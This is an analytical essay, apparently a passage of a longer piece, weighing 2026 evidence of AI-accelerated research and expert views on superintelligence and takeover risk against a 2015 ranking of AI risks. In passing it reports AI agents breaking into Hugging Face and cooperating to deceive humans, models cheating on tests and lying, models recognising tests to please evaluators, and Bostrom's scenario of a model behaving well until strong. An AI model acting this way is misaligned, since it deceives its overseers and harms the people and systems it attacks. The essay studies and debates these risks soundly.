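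The amount of code may be a better clue. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considered the case where other work strictly limits how much code programmers can produce. If that work had taken half their time, even instant coding could at most have doubled their output. The actual rise was far larger, so either other work is not such a strict limit, or much of the extra code is worth little. One reader favoured the second explanation, since engineers can now test many more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

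Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on this risk did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

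In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had clearly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2x and called a higher figure plausible, while METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's main indicators. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

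On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts an expected speed-up as well as an observed one, so the statement is an unusually well-informed forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

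### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's figures seem to count against runaway self-improvement. Its capability index had risen steadily, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited more computing power and organisational investment. But Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, later called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview published by The News International on 29 November.

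He meant AI helping to build its successors, which can be important without changing the trend. If good ideas become harder to find, a company needs more research effort every year to keep improving at the same rate, and AI may now supply some of that effort. Google DeepMind's steady trend would then be evidence against an acceleration but not against a large contribution from AI. Still, an index the company tracked over time deserves more weight than a general remark in an interview.

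OpenAI's record covers 13 models and uses the average penalty −ln *p* on a fixed sample of the company's own code, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the right next fragment. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began solving open mathematical problems about 0.76. The typical probability therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines and found that the penalty had fallen by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the recent pace, compared with almost three years at the old one.

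The seven-fold figure is high largely because progress in the earlier period was slow. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the penalty hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable through reasoning and later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI speeding up research: OpenAI had trouble scaling up the first stage of training for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated human research and unused computing power all at once. In a footnote to Pachocki's post, OpenAI also attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, but says AI has made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models.

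There are also technical doubts. Newer OpenAI models divide text into different fragments, which affects the average penalty per fragment, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Two broader capability indexes don't show the same break. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesised that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

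### Telling an acceleration from an explosion

If a developer's software goes from doubling in quality every 12 months to doubling every six, and stays at that rate, progress has accelerated greatly but there is no explosion. In an explosion, each doubling takes less time than the last because AI has become better at research. At least three successive periods are needed to see one begin, and the measurements for Anthropic and OpenAI mostly compare only two periods.

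A successful new method can also speed up progress for a while, even if people do all the research. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had already accelerated around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which benefited from more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer. The fourth measure, based on coding tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

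An explosion would be hard to recognise early, even with perfect knowledge of its cause. In the feedback model, the second doubling takes 10.4 months if *r* is 1.25 and 14.3 months if *r* is 0.8. These values lead to very different futures, but the difference in doubling time at that stage is smaller than METR's uncertainty about the current speed at Anthropic.

The evidence up to December 2026 supports Dietterich and Horvitz's caveat about significant jumps better than their doubts about self-improvement. AI is very probably speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, with people still in charge. No measurement shows runaway self-improvement. But METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several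 times during the study.

Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they divide computing power between uses, how many researchers they employ and how much of their research budget goes on computing instead of people. If companies published several years of these figures, outsiders could estimate whether labour or experiments limit progress. That matters more for an explosion than whether the current speed-up is 1.5 or 2. Anthropic showed METR some of this information, but redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks from the public report.

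## Was superintelligence ranked too low?

Dietterich and Horvitz thought that losing control of superintelligent machines was very unlikely and far off, and that researchers should concentrate on nearer problems. Each of these three judgements can be wrong while the others are right. For example, an asteroid large enough to end civilisation is very unlikely to hit in any given year, but it could hit next year. A danger can also be likely and close even if researchers can't do anything useful about it yet.

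### What their colleagues thought

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They invited 1,634 researchers, and 352 (21%) replied. Respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. Assuming such machines existed, respondents then assigned probabilities to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The median respondent gave 5% to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

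Grace and her colleagues also described Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine will do harm if its goal leaves out things people care about. About 70% of respondents considered this at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

A year after the October article, most of the researchers who replied agreed with it about priorities, and roughly agreed about how distant the risk was. They disagreed about how large it was, since few people would call a one-in-twenty chance of something like extinction "very small".

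Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and, with researchers from more conferences, in 2023.

| Survey | Replies | Response rate | Year by which the chance reaches 50% | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

Between the last two surveys, in the year after ChatGPT's release, the date by which researchers expected such machines moved 13 years earlier, but their median estimate of the chance of disaster did not change.

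The answers depend heavily on wording. In 2023 one group of respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A different group gave a median of 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so many respondents probably had no firm number in mind. Similarly, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of full automation was 2047 when the question was about every task and 2116 when it was about every occupation.

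Campaigners tend to quote the higher figure. Aaron Scher of MIRI described the median view as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all", according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). His figure appears to come from the question about control, which also covered outcomes where people survive but permanently lose their power.

About 85% of the researchers invited in 2023 did not answer, and those who did are experts in building AI rather than in forecasting. They also replied before the events of 2026. The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction was never confined to outsiders, but they don't reliably measure how large the risk is.

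### The case that the ranking still holds

*AI as Normal Technology* defends a position close to the 2015 ranking. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor published the essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people to adopt them, and they expect the economic and social effects to take decades. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and think people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

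In a July 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid thing to worry about and said he was glad people were researching them. But he expects change to come more slowly than people who are alarmed do, because he sees many bottlenecks between a more capable model and its effects on the world.

That argument works better for some dangers than for others. A hospital or bank has to reorganise its work before AI can transform it, which takes years. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only computers and a way onto the internet. If people lose control of an AI system inside the company developing it, slow adoption elsewhere may not help much.

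In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor answered a critic who accepted their picture of the economy but wanted restrictions on what companies may release, because of the danger of cyberattacks and biological weapons. They preferred resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. They acknowledged that governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it, which is a serious weakness in a plan meant to replace restrictions.

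A 2026 reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, concedes that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the reply argues that this is the wrong question, because the most concrete catastrophic risk is biological. It also argues that some of the paper's predictions about AI's ability to forecast events and persuade people have already proved wrong or soon will.

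Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is blunter. His essay *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* responds to Anthropic employees who warned in September 2026 that AI might kill billions of people. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". But he doesn't name the key innovations he thinks are missing, so his claim is hard to check. Similarly confident claims about what language models would never do have often proved wrong, most recently in mathematics.

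Newport still wants governments to intervene, because he thinks companies that believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, also considers fears of a takeover overblown. He worries most about a few organisations controlling AI, because people will get nearly all their information through it. Neither man's main concern is among the five classes of 2015, so someone can agree that superintelligence belongs low on the list without accepting the rest of the order.

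### People who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, once agreed with Dietterich and Horvitz that superintelligence was far off. For most of his career he believed that machines much more intelligent than people would come only "in the very distant future", but he now thinks they are very close, according to *AI could wipe out humans in the next three years* (Linda Ikeji's Blog, 2026). In September 2026 he told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate", Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

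Paul Christiano's view has changed more, and in less time. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and he headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. According to Semafor, he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

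In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the text of the lecture, Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals deciding what happens on Earth, with anyone who tried to stop them, including the US president, as powerless as one person facing the US military. He has no quantitative model and considers any number a subjective opinion. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would expect the chance of a takeover to be something like a coin flip. He doesn't expect them to do that, so he hopes the probability is much lower, but he still considers the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic policies.

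He had been more precise in September, when he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). A constant risk of 4% a year would give a three-year figure of 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%. To reach 15%, the risk has to average nearly 6% a year over the last two years, so his numbers imply that the danger is growing.

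Christiano said that recent evidence had alarmed him. On a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours, the share AI systems completed acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year. In mathematics, he thought AI had produced more progress in October than the field had made in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he then asked what would happen if machine learning sped up in the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention. In two months he had raised his estimate of the probability of a sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds, though he had little confidence in the data.

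Progress of this kind is more relevant to whether AI systems could take over than to whether they would try. To argue that they would try, Christiano points to how developers train models, which he says makes the models want high scores and increasingly leads them to cheat and lie. There is strong evidence that some models cheat, but it is much less certain that a model that cheats on a test would come to want to rule the world. He described the harm from the summer's break-ins as "very small-scale".

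His roles could affect his judgement in either direction. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking for himself. He also runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that researches ways to make AI safe. Infobae repeats Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps such organisations raise money, though Gizmodo thought it would be cynical to explain the warnings by fundraising alone. He hasn't oversold the centre's work, and put its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

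Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, has become more hopeful. *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026) reported in January 2026 that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three years earlier he had felt desperate because he had no idea how to solve the problem. He now proposes a "Scientist AI", which would predict how the world works and answer questions truthfully without having goals of its own. Such a system could help with research and also check what agents with more autonomy were doing.

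Bengio was more confident that a solution exists, but he was not saying that the risk had turned out to be small. Most leading companies were building the goal-directed agents that worry him. He admitted that few people who work on catastrophic risks share his view, and he gave the interview six months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the same line of research, so their disagreement can't be explained by some of them not understanding neural networks.

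Individual estimates are also hard to compare because they describe different events. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. It also quotes Max Tegmark, who put the chance that people would lose control within a few decades "way above 50%" if companies raced to build superintelligent robots without restraint. Tegmark's figure is higher partly because he assumed the race and was estimating the chance of losing control, even if nobody died.

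### Preparing for something distant

Hinton's change of mind suggests that it was reasonable in 2015 to believe superintelligence was "far in the future". Russell and Bostrom thought even then that this was a bad reason to wait. In a May 2014 newspaper article, Russell, Hawking, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek imagined an advanced alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that people would hardly tell the aliens to call when they got here, but that the world was treating AI more or less that way.

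Bostrom gave a reason why late preparation might fail. A machine with bad goals could behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or change it, and then turn on them once it was strong enough. Good behaviour in tests would therefore be weak evidence that it was safe, and people might get only one attempt. He and the philosopher Vincent Müller also surveyed AI experts about superintelligence in 2012 and 2013, and the respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. However, only 170 of 549 people replied, and some had been invited because they attended conferences on the subject.

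The 2016 forecast shows why a distant median date is a poor guide to when to start research. Suppose it takes 15 years to learn how to control such machines. If the field started in 2046, aiming to finish by the median date of 2061, it would have a 50% chance of being too late. Starting in 2016 would be too late only if the machines came before 2031. Under the forecast, the chance of that was somewhat more than 10%, since the chance for the first nine years alone was 10%. The 15-year figure is invented, but the argument holds for any problem that takes a long time to solve and has an uncertain deadline.

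Early research can also address the wrong problems, because it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will work. In 2015 nobody knew that the most capable systems of 2026 would be language models. Research can also have mixed results. Developers used Christiano's invention, training with human feedback, to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive, and Hinton credits it with making their public release possible and giving OpenAI a huge advantage over Google, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. The technique therefore helped to start the race that Christiano now wants to slow down. He expects the technique to break down at some point as models become more capable.

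Russell and Bostrom were still right that judging the urgency of a distant danger requires an estimate of how long preparation would take, which Dietterich and Horvitz did not give. But Dietterich and Horvitz did ask for deeper study of the subject, so the disagreement was over how much research to do. A modest programme could probably have pursued most of the good ideas available in 2015.

### One problem or two

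Some people see no need to choose between near-term problems and superintelligence. The October article itself supports this view by linking runaway machines to the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Christiano similarly argues that the break-in at Hugging Face followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take control of everything.

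If he is right, a researcher who spent the past decade working on misread goals was also working on superintelligence, and the ranking mattered less in practice than one would think from the argument about it. Newport connects the two in the other direction. He thinks the pursuit of superintelligence causes ordinary harm because it leads companies to run reckless experiments.

The connection holds for only part of the 2015 list. Research on inattentive drivers or on young people's jobs does little to keep a superintelligent machine under control. Even risks with the same cause may need different remedies. After the July break-in, OpenAI could stop its agents, delete the accounts they had created and train later models differently. Engineers make most technology safe by learning from accidents in this way. A takeover in Christiano's sense is by definition an accident that nobody can stop,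 so people would have to prevent it without having seen one. This is a good reason to keep superintelligence as a separate item, wherever it ranks.

### Horvitz after 2015

In *AI People and Society*, a 2017 editorial for the journal Science, Horvitz wrote that "some fear" the rise of superintelligences, but did not say he shared that fear. In 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

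The signature conflicts with the October article's order of priorities, but it is not necessarily a reversal. The statement gives no probability or date, and someone who thought extinction very unlikely could sign it because extinction would be so bad.

Horvitz's later essay *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) lists recognised risks to information and the media, biosecurity, fairness, reliability, privacy and security, and discusses effects on jobs, education and human dignity. It does not mention extinction or losing control of AI. In February 2026 he told an audience at Stanford University that AI would alter the "trajectory of human existence" and that its full effects would take decades to understand. The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026) reports that a student who attended found the talk a welcome change from alarmism in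 Silicon Valley.

He sounded more worried that June, in an editorial for Science with Robert West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* quotes them as writing that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems "through recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". They feared that agents would drift towards communicating in ways people can't follow, and that models that recognise they are being tested might give the answers evaluators expect. If an AI system contributes to its own development, they wanted it to produce explanations that people can examine.

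This is a clear change from 2015 in two ways. Horvitz and Dietterich had treated the idea of machines redesigning themselves as speculation at odds with what computer scientists knew, whereas Horvitz and West described recursive design as already happening, though they didn't predict an intelligence explosion. Horvitz also seemed less sure that people would be proactive about AI, which had been his reason for confidence in January 2015. He and West warned that people might "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

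None of this is evidence about Dietterich's later views. He was aware of the wider worry before it was widely reported. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014), he said that the AI community was concerned about the risks advanced AI might pose to society.

### What eleven years without a catastrophe can prove

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2026 was 2% under one theory and 0.01% under another. Someone who considered the theories equally likely in 2015 would now give the more worrying one a probability of 0.98/(0.98 + 0.9999), or 49.5%, so eleven years without a catastrophe would have lowered their estimate by only half a percentage point. If the danger was far in the future, as Dietterich and Horvitz believed, the chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2026 was even smaller, and the absence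 of one is even weaker evidence.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion, since I. J. Good described one, should make us more sceptical about a catastrophe soon. But for most of those years no program could do any AI research, so both believers and sceptics would have expected no explosion.

His evidence from recent years would be more relevant, but it has problems. One graph shows AI progress without any sudden acceleration. He calculated the line from the growth of computing power and an established formula for how performance improves with it, so it would have been smooth regardless of how models actually performed. Another comparison shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending on research rose about fivefold. The maximum score is 100, so gains must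 shrink as models approach it. His paper also appeared before the 2026 measurements of faster progress at Anthropic and OpenAI.

### How much a warning sign proves

A **precursor** is an event that would be more likely if the risk were real, such as agents escaping from a test and attacking another company. Bayes' rule gives its effect:

new odds = old odds × *P*(precursor if the risk is real) / *P*(precursor if it is not).

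Suppose someone gives the risk a 1% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 99. They think the precursor had an 80% chance of happening by 2026 if the risk is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. The ratio of those two chances is 4, so the odds become 4 to 99 and the probability rises to 3.9%. The table shows the result for other ratios and for someone who starts at 10%.

| Ratio | Starting at 1% | Starting at 10% |
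|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 31% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 53% |

People can therefore agree on every fact about the break-in at Hugging Face, use the same ratio and still reach very different conclusions, because they started with very different beliefs. In practice they also dispute the ratio, mostly its denominator.

Newport thinks a break-in was likely whether or not superintelligence is a danger. He says OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released it with poor containment. An article from the University of Sydney similarly blames "a gross failure of security governance" at OpenAI. On this view, the break-in might have had a 70% chance of happening even if the risk isn't real. The ratio is then 80/70, or about 1.1, so the break-in is almost no evidence that the risk is real.

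Christiano replies, in effect, that sceptics didn't expect it. Linda Ikeji's Blog quotes him as saying that a year earlier, people would have called agents cooperating to deceive humans "crazy science fiction". Anyone who really thought so gave the event a low probability in a world without serious risk, and can't now call it unsurprising. This is a fair point against people who changed their account afterwards, but it has less force against those who always expected careless companies to have accidents. Neither side wrote down its probabilities in advance.

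The ratios for several incidents can be multiplied together only if the incidents are independent. Two independent precursors with a ratio of 4 each would raise a probability of 1% to 14%. But much the same kind of training lay behind the cheating on tests and the July break-in, so after accounting for the cheating, the break-in multiplies the odds by less than 4.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations. The title of their 2024 essay calls estimates of existential risk from AI "too unreliable to inform policy". They are similarly cautious about evidence that supports their own view. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025 and some readers adopted their view, they asked in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, how reliable those readers' evidence had been if one product could change their minds. The example above is useful for finding where people disagree,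 but it can't supply a probability that a government should act on.

### What would change people's minds

Waiting to see whether a takeover happens is a poor test of even Christiano's short forecast. Someone who thought his estimate of a 15% chance within three years and an estimate near zero were equally likely to be right would still give his a 46% chance of being right after three years without a takeover. Predictions about what should happen before a takeover are more useful.

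The strongest evidence against the sceptics would be AI that does open-ended research without people choosing the questions. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that agents can't yet do this, in an August 2026 essay that they summarise in *At a glance*. If agents could, and each improvement in AI then took less time than the last, it would be much harder to argue that the effects will take decades. Newport's explanation would be weaker if agents attacked outsiders while doing an ordinary job with ordinary safeguards, because carelessness would no longer account for the attacks. If an agent treated the people supervising it as obstacles, that would be one of the two elements that Christiano says were missing from the July break-in.

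Christiano's side should worry less if companies give AI most of their research work and research still doesn't speed up in 2027 and 2028. Anyone who fears that misbehaviour grows with ability should worry less if several generations of increasingly capable models cheat less, including in real use, where nothing indicates a test. A working version of Bengio's system would also be reassuring if it stayed honest when it was more capable than the people checking it.

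Companies hold most of the records that could settle these points, so outsiders have to guess at the ratio. Christiano complained about this after METR's study of Anthropic.
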